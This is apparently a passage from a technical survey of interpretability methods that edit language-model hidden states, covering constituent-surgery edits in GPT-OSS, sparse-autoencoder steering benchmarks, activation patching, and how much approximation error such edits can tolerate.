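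| Token whose vector changes | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| The | nothing | nothing |
| spy | *spy* as subject, at the subject | *astronaut* as subject, at the subject |
| helped | *spy* as subject, at the verb | *astronaut* as subject, at the verb |
| the | *spy* as subject, at the object's article | *astronaut* as subject, at the object's article |
| poet | *spy* as subject, at the object | *astronaut* as subject, at the object |
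| . | *spy* as subject, at the period | *astronaut* as subject, at the period |

The first vector stays the same because "The" comes before "spy". The other five change at all 25 layers, so replacing one word means editing at least 125 vectors. If the edit works, GPT-OSS writes "The poet was helped by the astronaut."

Edits that replace a filler were generally very accurate. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the code task, McCoy and colleagues changed a letter in a list (99% success), the number of times a function repeats a list (100%), which function the program calls (95%) and which list it calls the function on (96%). The last two edits can change the entire answer, for example from a reversed list to a different list with a letter added at the end.

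### Moving a word

An edit can also keep the filler and change its role. Turning "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists" means subtracting *polite* as an adjective of the object and adding it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS handles position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention, so it has no built-in position vectors for such an edit to adjust, and any position information in its hidden states is learned.

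| Change of structure | Edit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swapping two numbers in a sum | 0.978 |
| Moving a letter from one list to another in code | 0.950 |
| Moving an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Moving a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Moving a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

The last three come from the task of changing a sentence to the present tense. Moving a relative clause requires editing many filler-role pairs at once. In one example, a verb must also change from singular to plural because the move gives it a different subject. The edit doesn't specify the verb's ending, so GPT-OSS must derive it from the edited structure.

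Average accuracy was 0.903 across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials of each. The ten results above average 0.96, so if each counts as one type, the remaining 21 average about 0.87.

Some of these failures may be GPT-OSS's own mistakes, because even a perfect edit would lead to a wrong answer on any new input that GPT-OSS would get wrong anyway. The 90% rate can't count as evidence that the model's symbols are only approximate without a comparison to GPT-OSS's accuracy on the new inputs given as ordinary text.

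McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors of the word they wanted to change, not those of later tokens. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for changing a structure. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads information about structure over many tokens. The role scheme would lead us to expect this. If *polite* belongs to the subject, the vectors for "economists" and "stopped" should contain it. In the original sentence they can't, because "polite" comes after them.

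### Sentence structure or word order

Moving an adjective from object to subject also moves it earlier in the sentence, so the edits might work by changing the adjective's position rather than its grammatical role. This is a serious possibility because roles based on word position fit GPT-OSS almost as well as grammatical roles do on the three language tasks.

To find out, McCoy and colleagues paired up edits that are identical in terms of word order but differ in grammar:

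- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth position to the eighth. In the first sentence, it moves from a phrase attached to the subject into the object of the verb. In the second, it moves from the object into a phrase attached to the object. The edit made for one sentence should work just as well on the other if the edits change only word order, but should fail if they change grammatical structure.

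The researchers did this for two tasks, with both prepositional phrases and relative clauses, and for moves in both directions. In each pair of scores below, the first is for the sentence whose subject has the extra phrase, and the second is for the sentence whose object has it.

| Task | Extra phrase | Adjective moves | Edit made for this sentence | Edit made for the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
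| Passive | Prepositional | later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passive | Prepositional | earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passive | Relative clause | later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive | Relative clause | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| Present tense | Prepositional | later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Present tense | Prepositional | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
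| Present tense | Relative clause | earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

Twelve of the 16 mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time, so word order cannot be the whole explanation. The other four, which all involve relative clauses, succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time.

One possible reason is that GPT-OSS encodes a mixture of grammar and word order, which McCoy and colleagues consider plausible, so an edit with the right word order and the wrong grammar is sometimes close enough. The grammatical positions may also be more alike in these sentences than in those with prepositional phrases, where "popular librarian" is the object of a verb in one sentence and of a preposition in the other. In both "The miner who the professor stops advises the careful ambassador" and "The miner stops the professor who advises the careful ambassador", "careful" describes the person being advised,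 although "advises" is the main verb in the first and part of a relative clause in the second. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case, roles that the researchers treated as entirely distinct seem to overlap in the model.

### Predicting the difference between two hidden states

Constituent surgery assumes that replacing one part of a structure shifts the hidden state by the same amount whatever the other parts are. Zhang and McCoy tested this in their small recurrent networks using real hidden states. If the assumption holds, then

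h(2 1 7) − h(3 1 0) + h(3 5 0) ≈ h(2 5 7)

The researchers compared the left-hand side with the hidden states of all the test sequences, and the closest hidden state was the correct one 99.2% of the time.

The shifts are less uniform in ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. The same change of subject in different sentences produced shifts with an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The shifts predicted by a TPR had a similarity of 0.94 to the real ones. The average of many real shifts would also score about 0.94 (the square root of 0.89), so the TPR does about as well as any single fixed shift could be expected to.

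Zhang and McCoy then used predicted shifts for *activation patching*, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another to find where a model stores a piece of information. They gave language models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". In ordinary patching, they copied the vector for one token at one layer from a run in which a linguist did the seeing, and measured how far this moved the model towards answering "linguist". In the TPR version, they instead took the vector from the original run and added the predicted shift from *actor* to *linguist* as subject.

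| Model | Correlation with ordinary patching | Average difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The match held across layers and token positions, including the shift in where patching has an effect, from the subject in early layers to the final token in later ones. Some of this agreement is expected, because any patch has little effect at a position that doesn't influence the answer. But the predicted vectors also had the right effect where patching did change the answer.

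This result is much better than the TPRs' modest fit to whole hidden states in the same three models would suggest, because the TPR predicts only a difference. The edited vector keeps the part of the real vector that the TPR doesn't explain, and any error that is the same for both prompts cancels out. Constituent surgery has the same advantage. Both methods test whether a TPR predicts how a hidden state changes when one word changes, and a TPR could pass that test while describing the rest of the hidden state badly.

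The patching experiment also doesn't show that pairs share parts, since two unrelated vectors for *actor as subject* and *linguist as subject* would give the same difference. Moving a word to a new role in GPT-OSS doesn't show this either, because the researchers had fitted the TPR to examples of the word in both roles. An edit using a pair withheld from the fitting would be a stronger test, but no one has tried it yet.

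### Steering with features

People who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually have a looser aim, which is to make a model's text lean towards some concept. This is called *steering*. A common method sets the strength of one feature to a chosen value and keeps the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild:

edited state = hidden state + (new strength − old strength) × feature direction

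If a researcher raises the strength of a baseball feature from 0 to 200, the edit adds 200 times the feature's direction to the hidden state, usually at every token. The edit doesn't specify what role baseball should have in the sentence.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of getting a model to include a concept. The study used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and had the models respond to ordinary instructions. A language model then scored each response from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a response with a 0 on any of them gets 0.

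| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and add the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between hidden states with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the feature's direction | 0.165 |

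SAE features did badly even though Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.903 for GPT-OSS, because that test counted exact matches to the one correct output for each edit, while many different responses could earn full marks in this one.

The features' names may partly explain the poor results. Wu and colleagues used names that a language model generated from example texts that activated each feature, and they note that such names often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued later in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features.

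Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found further support for this. They named features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They named a feature after a tag if it was active often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting.

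This is a real improvement, but the comparison favours SAEs because Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not how often a researcher who wants a particular concept will find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a model in practice.

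### Why a correlated feature can be the wrong one to edit

A feature that is good for detecting a concept may not be good for introducing it. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they detected each concept in labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that are equal on every natural input, such as [3, 3] or [5, 5], and the output is the second number. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect, so editing [3, 3] to [4, 3] leaves the output at 3. No amount of natural data could reveal this, because the two numbers are always equal in it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without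 further assumptions about the network, data from unedited runs can't determine the effect of moving hidden states in a direction in which they don't naturally vary.

With access to the network, a researcher can calculate the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each number in the hidden state changes. To predict an edit's effect, the researcher multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the edit and adds the results. In the example, the gradient is [0, 1] and the edit is [1, 0], so the predicted effect is 0, which is correct.

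Guo and colleagues found a case in Gemma-2-9B where a larger edit had a smaller effect. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method based on how features vary with the answer selected 39 features for this task. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Removing the top-ranked feature was an edit four times as large, but it barely changed the probability. The gradient closely predicted both results.

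They repeated the comparison with four pairs of models and SAEs, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted 91 to 97% of the time whether the answer would become more or less likely. Correlation did so only 17 to 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because many of its predictions were exactly zero and the researchers counted those as wrong. The correlations came from the last token, so they predicted no effect for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens.

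Gradients are reliable only for fairly small edits. They still predicted the direction of the effect when the researchers added a feature at its highest naturally occurring strength. At five times that strength, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Researchers who steer strongly therefore have to run the edited model to measure the effect.

Constituent surgery partly avoids this problem because its edits match differences between real sentences. If the TPR is accurate, changing *spy* to *astronaut* produces a hidden state close to one that GPT-OSS would compute for ordinary text. Adding a large multiple of a single feature need not match any such difference, so it can produce hidden states unlike any that the model normally computes.

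### Unintended changes

For both methods, researchers know more about whether an edit has its intended effect than about what else it changes. In *AxBench*, instruction-following scores fell steadily as Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, whichever method they used. When they steered earlier layers too strongly, the concept itself also became less evident. These scores show that the responses got worse, but not what went wrong.

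The test of the GPT-OSS edits is stricter in one way, since a single wrong word counts as a failure, but it checks the answer to only one question. After changing *spy* to *astronaut*, a researcher could also ask GPT-OSS who was helped, or whether the sentence mentions a spy, to check whether some trace of the old word remains. McCoy and colleagues did not report such tests, or how the edits changed the model's confidence. Researchers checked belief-vector and codebook edits in small transformers more fully in this respect, by comparing the model's probabilities after the edit with those expected for the new state. No one has yet tried TPR edits on free-form text, where there is often no single correct output to compare with.

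Seeing what an edit does can also correct a researcher's idea of what a feature means. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed the strength of SAE features in vision models and turned the edited vectors back into images. Of two features that were active on nearly the same images, one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was. They then had a language model guess which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. Showing it the edited images along with ordinary examples of strong and weak activation improved its accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by less than two percentage points each time.

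Smaller edits might have fewer side effects. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) steered models by changing a few neurons, which here means individual numbers in the outputs of the models' attention heads. By changing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, they could make three models perform tasks such as translating a word into French without instructions or examples. Average accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model and type of task.

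A small edit can still be unspecific, though. When Ernst and colleagues used 256 neurons to steer Gemma-2-9B towards 150 different concepts, 81 of the neurons appeared in the edits for more than 80% of the concepts. Most of these neurons probably help the model express concepts in general, so edits with unrelated purposes would often change the same neurons.

### Several edits at once

If a hidden state is a sum of separate parts, researchers should be able to combine edits by adding them. Moving a relative clause in GPT-OSS is some evidence that this works, since it changes many filler-role pairs at once. But those changes all belong to one coherent new sentence. McCoy and colleagues did not report how accuracy changes with the number of unrelated edits, such as replacing the subject, moving an adjective and replacing the object.

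Even if edits add up exactly in the hidden state, their effects on the output may not, because later layers are nonlinear. Ernst and colleagues measured this for pairs of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B as it translated English words into French. They chose the pairs from the 16 neurons that a version of the gradient method had ranked as most helpful. Changing some of these neurons made the correct answer less likely, and the best strength for one neuron's edit could depend on the strength of the other's.

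They therefore adjusted all the neurons together over up to 50 steps, recalculating the effects as they went. When they instead used the first estimates with one common strength, average accuracy with 64 neurons fell to between 0.53 and 0.74. These edits changed individual neurons, rather than filler-role pairs, to trigger a whole task, so they may interact more strongly than TPR edits do.

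## How much error an edit can tolerate

Edits to GPT-OSS succeed about 90% of the time, even though the tensor product representation (TPR) behind them only approximates the model's hidden states. Researchers can use algebra to work out part of how much more error the edits could tolerate, but they also have to measure how errors in hidden states affect networks.

### The error in an edited vector

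Write t(x) for the approximation of the hidden state for input x, and e(x) for the leftover:

h(x) = t(x) + e(x)

Suppose the network is processing x, and a researcher wants it to continue as if the input were x′. The ideal vector is h(x′). Replacing the hidden state with t(x′) misses it by e(x′). An edit subtracts t(x) and adds t(x′), which gives

h(x) − t(x) + t(x′) = t(x′) + e(x)

and misses the ideal vector by e(x) − e(x′). Any error common to both inputs cancels.

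Which of the two comes closer depends on how alike the leftovers are. Suppose both vary around zero with the same average squared length v, and let ρ be their correlation (1 if they are always identical, 0 if they are unrelated). The average squared error is v for a replacement and

v + v − 2ρv = 2v(1 − ρ)

for an edit, so editing is more accurate when ρ is above 1/2. A compromise is to keep only a fraction ρ of the old leftover, which lowers the error to v(1 − ρ²). These formulas follow from the definitions and are not experimental findings.

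| Correlation ρ | Replacement | Edit | Edit keeping a fraction ρ of the leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 2v | v |
| 0.5 | v | v | 0.75v |
| 0.9 | v | 0.2v | 0.19v |

A researcher can estimate ρ by running the network on pairs of inputs and comparing their leftovers. ρ should be high when the inputs differ in one word and lower when an edit rearranges the sentence. Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment is consistent with this. The predicted shifts worked almost perfectly even though the TPRs fit only modestly, so the leftovers for the two prompts must have been nearly the same or differed in ways that did not affect the models' outputs.

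### The margin condition

An error matters only if it changes the output. The simplest case is a linear readout, which scores each possible output by taking the inner product of the hidden state with a direction w for that output. The margin is the preferred output's lead over a rival. For outputs A and B,

margin = (w_A − w_B) · h

An error d changes this lead by (w_A − w_B) · d, which can't be larger than the length of w_A − w_B times the length of d. A therefore stays ahead of B whenever

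length of d < margin / length of (w_A − w_B)

This also follows from the definitions. If the margin is 4 and the difference has length 2, every error shorter than 2 is safe, but an error of length 2 in exactly the wrong direction produces a tie.

The relevant margin is the one the network would have on the new input, not the old one. The condition also has to hold for every other output, and the runner-up doesn't always have the lowest limit. If the runner-up is 4 points behind A and the difference between their directions has length 1, the limit is 4. If a third output is 5 points behind but its difference from A has length 2.5, its limit is only 2. In a language model, the condition applies to the last hidden state after normalisation.

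Most errors shift the score gap less than a worst-case error of the same length would. GPT-OSS-20b's hidden states have 2,880 dimensions, so a random error of length 50 typically extends only 50/√2,880 ≈ 0.93 along any given direction. With a difference of length 2, it typically moves the score gap by about 1.9, which is less than half the margin of 4, even though the error is 25 times as long as the worst-case limit. The shifts are roughly normally distributed, so B would overtake A about 1.6% of the time.

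The same calculation gives the longest tolerable error for a chosen failure rate:

| Acceptable chance that B overtakes A | Longest tolerable error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100, random direction | 46 |
| 1 in 1,000, random direction | 35 |
| 1 in 10,000, random direction | 29 |
| None, whatever the direction | just under 2 |

The errors an approximation actually leaves may be more harmful than random ones, as the experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) showed. An error needs only slight alignment with the worst direction to cause trouble. At length 50, it closes the gap if its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.04, about twice the typical value for a random direction.

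### Errors that pass through many layers

Most edits change earlier hidden states, so their errors pass through more layers before the readout. One could extend the margin condition to these edits by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch an error. If each of 24 layers could stretch an error by a factor of at most 1.5, the product would be about 17,000, and the safe length for an error entering the first layer would fall from 2 to about 0.0001.

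Multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify an error gives a valid bound, but it is usually far too high, because the direction one layer amplifies most is rarely the one the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can triple an error, so the bound is 9, but the two together leave every error unchanged. The bound is also too high because it must hold for hidden states that no real text would produce.

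A researcher can instead use the gradient to estimate how a particular error will change the margin. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on errors caused by rewording a prompt. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and gave it 2,394 reworded versions, 193 of which led to wrong answers. For each version, they multiplied the change in the hidden state halfway through the model by the gradient of the margin. They predicted that the answer would change if the estimated drop in the margin was larger than the margin itself.

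The method almost never predicted a failure. It also ranked the rewrites by risk poorly, scoring 0.683, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original margin alone scored 0.869. Combining the margin with the size of the change entering a short stretch of late layers, and with how much the change grew there, raised the score to 0.953. The margin is therefore a good guide to risk, but a linear estimate from the middle of the model doesn't reliably predict what later layers do with an error. The gradient may work better for small edits than for reworded prompts, which change hidden states in many places at once.

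Hu and colleagues also found that the effect of a shift of a given size depends on its direction. Shifting the output of one late attention layer towards its value for the original wording corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers. Random shifts of the same size corrected none in 108 attempts. In a follow-up, they put the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order and none did in all four. The order of the options can therefore determine whether a model tolerates a given disturbance.

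### Stable regions

Later layers can also shrink errors. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed that a real hidden state should sit on a plateau, where small changes barely affect the output. They also expected networks to be more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus by moving a hidden state in 50 steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The output stayed almost constant at first, changed sharply partway, and then stayed almost constant again. The change became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Several other model families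 showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

An edit can tolerate a large error if it lands well inside such a region, but very little near a boundary. But the plateaus were much weaker for similar prompts. When two prompts differed only in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model changed steadily all the way from one to the other. Replacing one noun with another is this kind of change, so plateaus may protect the most precise edits the least. The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish similar prompts more finely.

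The protection also depends on where the error enters. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each additional layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundaries. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant during the movement eliminated the plateaus, while holding attention outputs constant had little effect. The edits to GPT-OSS changed all 25 layers, so some of their error entered close to the output, where few layers remained to reduce it.

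### Sensitive directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far they could push an early hidden state in different directions before the plateau ended. When they measured change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. An error's length alone is therefore a poor predictor of its effect, even within one layer of one model.

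They also tested whether networks single out directions that correspond to concepts, such as wealth or gender. If two such directions break the plateau at lengths a₁ and a₂, their model of a mixture with components a and b is

(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1

where b₁ stands for the second length, a₂. With p = 2, only the overall size matters. A higher p means that a mixture has to be larger than a pure concept direction to have the same effect. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions and other controls. Values for the concept directions stayed above 2 in all six models they tested.

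The difference is consistent but small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, a p of 2.42 means that an even mixture of them has to be only about 6% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4.

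SAE features also differ in how strongly they affect a model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that features had larger effects on the model's output when they came from SAEs that use fewer features at a time. An approximation with a small error in one of those features could do more damage than one with a larger but more scattered error.

### When error correction undoes an edit

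The same mechanism that removes errors can also remove a deliberate edit if it is too small. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) maps the regions where a model's layers pull nearby hidden states together, called *basins*, and the regions where they push them apart. Hidden states from unrelated texts usually lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while artificial vectors with the same means and covariances tended to share a basin. On this account, steering works by moving a hidden state across a barrier, and fails if it moves the state too little or too far.

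They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they adjusted the steering strength so that the hidden state reached the lowest point of the next basin. The results below are for web text. Punctuation and other tokens that belong to neither language make up the rest.

| Steering strength | Chinese tokens | Non-Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the languages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
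| Tuned, but the same for every token | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adjusted to reach the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Adjusting the strength for each token helped, though most of the improvement had already come from ordinary tuning. The results still fell short of those with the best possible strength, which shows that the bottom of a basin isn't always the best target.

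An edit can fail even if its error is small, because the intended change is also small. Constituent surgery avoids some of this risk by copying the size of a real difference between two sentences. But the basins may not describe precise edits well. Most of these edits involve hidden states of the same token in slightly different contexts, where Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated structure.

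### Errors over several edits

At the average accuracy of 0.903 that McCoy and colleagues report, five independent edits in a row would all succeed 0.903⁵ = 60% of the time, and ten would all succeed 36% of the time. They did not measure these rates, and independence is a strong assumption. Most runs would have no failures if the same difficult inputs caused every failure, but almost every long run would contain one if two failures never occurred in the same run.

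| Number of edits | All succeed, if failures never coincide | If independent | If failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 52% | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 3% | 36% | 90% |

For ten independent edits to all succeed 90% of the time, each would need an accuracy of about 99%.

These figures suit edits to separate inputs. Edits to the same hidden state behave differently, because the intermediate approximations cancel. If three edits turn x₀ into x₁, then x₂, then x₃, the final vector is

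h(x₀) − t(x₀) + t(x₁) − t(x₁) + t(x₂) − t(x₂) + t(x₃) = t(x₃) + e(x₀)

The error is e(x₀) − e(x₃), the same as for a single edit from x₀ to x₃. As the sentence becomes less like the original, ρ should fall towards 0 and the average squared error should rise towards 2v, but it won't keep growing with every edit. Once ρ drops below 1/2, it is better to discard the old leftover and use t(x₃) alone. An experiment could check this derivation by measuring edit accuracy after one, two, five and ten changes to the same sentence.

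Errors do not cancel this way when steering uses separately estimated directions. Five unrelated errors of equal length combine into one √5, or about 2.2, times as long. In the earlier example, with a margin of 4, this raises the typical shift in the score gap from 1.9 to 4.2 and the chance of failure from 1.6% to 17%. Treating the five edits as separate chances to fail would give only 8%. Five errors in the same direction would be even worse. Even when errors simply add in the hidden state, their effects may not, because changes in different layers interact, as Ernst and colleagues found for pairs of neurons.

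### Testing for rare failures

An edit can succeed in every trial and still have a substantial failure rate. If an edit fails 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 trials will all succeed. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

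McCoy and colleagues ran 100 trials of each type of edit. Edits that changed how many times a function repeats a list succeeded every time, but their true failure rate could still be nearly 3%. Edits that changed which function the program calls succeeded 95% of the time, and their true accuracy could be between 89 and 98%. These results are precise enough to show that the edits generally work, but far too imprecise for a use in which failures must be very rare. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

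All these limits apply only if the trials resemble later use. A million edits to short sentences from one template would not show how often edits to legal contracts fail.

### Certifying an average

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to make such claims precise. A researcher first states which inputs and which interventions a claim covers, then chooses a score between 0 and 1, such as whether an edit succeeded. The claim concerns the average of that score, and the method puts an interval around it. In the simplest version, an interval of ±ε that is wrong with probability at most δ needs

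n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. With 95% confidence, ±5 percentage points takes 738 trials and ±1 point takes about 18,400. This formula works for any score between 0 and 1, but it is wasteful for rare failures. An interval of ±0.01 points would take about 184 million trials, whereas the calculation for all-or-nothing scores needs only about 30,000 clean ones to set a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The formula also requires the researcher to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will overstate the accuracy. Asiaee therefore provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One version narrows faster when the scores vary little. In a test on a network that classifies handwritten digits, this version certified a fidelity of at least 90% after 64 trials, while a simpler version needed 1,141.

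In the same test, the score depended strongly on the size of the intervention. Asiaee reduced a layer from 512 units to 256 and checked whether the smaller network reacted like the original when units were swapped between two images. With the best method of choosing units, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, high accuracy on one-word edits might not carry over to edits that change half a sentence.

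### Finding the inputs on which an explanation works

An average success rate of 90% could mean that every input has a 10% chance of failure, or that a tenth of inputs always fail. In the second case, a researcher who can recognise the bad inputs can avoid making edits on them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan et al., 2026) looks for groups of inputs on which an explanation almost always holds. The method connects two inputs if swapping the relevant part of their hidden states has the predicted effect in both directions. It then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

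One test used texts describing ten people who each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about one of them. The explanation tested was that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the answer by the position of the description. Swaps between inputs succeeded for only 24% of all pairs. The explanation worked well for questions about the first three descriptions or the last, but not for those in between. A classifier using SAE features could pick out new inputs on which the swaps succeeded 98% of the time.

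A group within which swaps work reliably isn't always useful for editing, though. Li and colleagues also tested a part of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states that supposedly held the language spoken in a city. Swapping this part between cities worked only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Success within a group is easy because swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything. Changing a city's language requires swaps between the groups, and those mostly failed.

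### Guarantees for every allowed intervention

When even one failure is unacceptable, a researcher needs a guarantee that covers every allowed intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the existing data. They repeatedly perform an intervention whose result the remaining candidates disagree about, then discard those that predicted it wrongly. They stop when no allowed intervention, up to a chosen cost, can separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the effect of every such intervention, within a tolerance when the quantities are continuous.

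In a test on networks that read coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 changes per image. The weak point is the assumption that the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the method could issue a false guarantee without warning. Testing 20 more random changes exposed only 69% of these guarantees. For a language model, it would be much harder to write a list of candidates that is sure to include the true explanation.

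In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and others used explanations of a network to prove statements about its accuracy. The most direct way to prove such a statement is to run the network on every possible input. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing that many inputs behave alike, but the proof must then allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and his colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and more faithful explanations generally gave tighter limits. Their main obstacle was leftover error with no known structure. Each such error has to be given its worst possible value in the proof, and these worst cases compound, much like the stretching factors of successive layers.

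### Choosing a tolerance

None of these methods derives a general threshold for acceptable error. Asiaee's method takes the required fidelity as an input, Li and colleagues chose 98%, and Khanzadeh and colleagues let the researcher set the tolerance and the maximum cost. No single limit on R² or on the length of the error would work for all edits. In the example with a linear readout, the tolerable length ranged from just under 2 to 46, depending on the error's direction and the acceptable failure rate. If the margin were 1 instead of 4, each of those lengths would be a quarter as large.

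A researcher can still work out a tolerance for a particular use. Suppose someone needs ten edits and can accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one fails. It is enough for each edit to have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, whether or not the failures are independent. With a margin of 4 and random errors, each edit can then tolerate an error of length 29. Confirming the failure rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If an adversary can choose inputs that push the error in the worst direction, the tolerable length falls to 2. But for a researcher who only wants to learn whether a model uses a certain structure, a failed edit wastes only one trial, and an accuracy of 90% may be enough.
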